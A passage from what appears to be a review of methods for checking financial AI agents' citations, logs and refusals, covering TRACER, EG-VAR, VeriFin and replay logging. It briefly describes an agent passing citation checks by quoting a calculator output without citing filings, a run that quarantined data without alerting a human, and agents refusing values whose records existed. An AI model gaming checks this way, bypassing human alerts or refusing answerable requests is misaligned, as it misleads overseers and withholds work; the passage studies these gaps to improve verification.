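Provenance F1 compares the agent's records with reference records. The share of correct answers rose by 2.6 percentage points when the examples included records, and by another 4.7 after reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues also emphasize a 23.8-point lead over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model is from 2025 and was not trained on this task.

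These results are encouraging because Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding correct answers alone did not clearly improve citation faithfulness. Removing either of TRACER's two citation rewards lowered both accuracy and provenance F1. But no run removed both, so it's unclear how much reinforcement learning would have helped without them.

The test is easier than a financial calculation in some ways, because its questions take fewer than two tool calls on average. A language model judges whether the records are valid. Yu and colleagues say that a valid record doesn't prove the model being tested used the evidence.

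The format also doesn't guarantee that a calculated figure can be traced to its source. A calculator's output counts as a tool result, so an agent could write "revenue grew 15%", quote the output of 15, and pass all three checks without citing either filing. The reward for citing more of the tool calls discourages this but doesn't prevent it. A stricter format would require a separate record for each calculator input.

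### Logging enough to run an answer again

Rerunning the agent, unlike rechecking a proof, requires it to behave the same way twice. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists what the log needs for a rerun. The log should identify the case, model, prompt, tool definitions, stopping rule, state of the data and the software that extracts the final answer. It should also contain the sampling settings that the provider actually received. For each attempt, including retries, it should record the tool calls in order, with their arguments, results and errors. A tester can then supply the saved results or let the agent call the live tools again, though the answer may change if the data has changed.

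Khatchadourian separates repeatability from support and defines the latter as:

Support = checkable claims that the logged evidence supports / all checkable claims

Suppose an answer gives revenues of 400 and 460 and growth of 15%, but the log contains only the 2025 row, which supports one of the revenue figures. One of the three claims is supported, so the score is 33%. If the log contains both rows, the score is 100%, provided the rule allows two records to jointly support one claim. If the evidence wasn't saved, the evaluator should report that instead of giving a score.

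The paper analyzes 2,957 runs on simulated compliance alerts and data errors. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. Such variation can be harmless, since the order of two lookups may not matter. But in one case, all three runs ended with "quarantine" and only the first called the tool that alerts a human.

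An agent can also give the same answer every time without that answer being correct or based on evidence. IBM's Granite 3.3 made the same decision in all eight runs of each of 50 compliance cases, but it never called a tool, so it had looked up no evidence. The decisions may not even have been the model's own, because the software recorded "investigate" whenever it couldn't extract an answer.

The study did not measure support. When decisions varied between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the tool outputs empty, so the evidence was missing from the cases where an investigator would need it most. Developers should save the original results before software summarizes or scores them.

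### Was it the right record, and was anything missing?

The table compares four designs. VeriFin, the checker by Hall and colleagues, doesn't follow the agent's own records, but a developer could use it to decide which figures to release.

| Design | Is the calculation valid? | Is it the right record? | Is any needed record missing? | Did the system read the question correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
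| PCN | Covers only copied numbers | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| EG-VAR | Proved | Depends on the goal and the lifts | Covers all rows of the given table | Not checked |
| TRACER | A model judges | A model judges | Not checked | Not checked after training |
| VeriFin | Proved | Matches concept, period and unit | Requires every operand in the formula | Checks that the formula has an outside source |

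A missing record is easy to overlook when a tool returns only part of its results. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) gives the example of a database that finds 343 matching rows but returns only the first 100. If 12 of those 100 meet a further condition, the true total could be anywhere from 12 to 255, because any of the other 243 rows might meet it too. An agent that answers "12" can cite a genuine source for each of the 12 rows, but its total may still be wrong.

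A gate could catch this error if the log contained the total number of matches, and it could then release the range instead of the number. EG-VAR avoids the problem within a table because its tools count and add over every row. But neither approach can show that the database itself is complete. That requires a separate record of its completeness, as with the list of Vera's trips.

To check that a figure comes from the right record, Zhu and colleagues propose a gate that would release it only if the correct binding appears in its log. The gate would have to determine the correct binding from tagged filings and accounting rules, without a reference answer. They haven't built it, and their benchmark suggests that doing so would be hard. The benchmark's reference answers depend on 216 rules, of which 194 are the researchers' own choices between reasonable options. Even with those answers, about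 one in five of the claims that their scorer failed on binding were right, and about one in twenty of those it passed were wrong. A gate without reference answers would probably make more mistakes.

### Cost and refusals

Solatorio's tags are easy to add wherever the data already come from a structured database, because comparing a number with a stored value takes almost no computation. However, any number the model fails to tag stays unverified.

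EG-VAR's main drawback is the work needed to prepare each source. A single table of country populations needed 63 lifts. That is reasonable for a database that people query every day, because the agent can reuse the lifts for all later questions, but much less so for a document that an agent opens once. Tagged company filings and databases with well-defined columns would need less preparation.

Using language models to check evidence is more flexible. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that accepts a verdict on an agent's work only if claims checked against the original log or files support it. The grader compares exact values mechanically and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model, which sees only the claim and the cited text. Grading 100 personal-assistant tasks, with an average of 26 criteria each, cost $298.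 That price, about $3 per task, is easier to justify for an investment report than for a single growth rate. In a separate test, the grader detected 97% of planted failures and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs.

Stricter rules also lead to more refusals. In the automatic test, EG-VAR gave no answer to 8 of 120 questions. Ren describes another case where the ordinary agent was right but EG-VAR abstained because the table's lifts didn't include the operation it needed. In NumTrace, which has no such gate, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each declined to give about 17–18% of the requested values, compared with 3.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek also had the most binding errors, so an evaluation that ignores refusals can't show whether an agent is more accurate or just more selective.

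An agent is right to refuse when the filing doesn't report the value, but sometimes it refuses because its search missed a record that exists. A gate can help in the second case if it reports what is missing. VeriFin reports the fact or formula it couldn't establish, so the agent can search for it before refusing.
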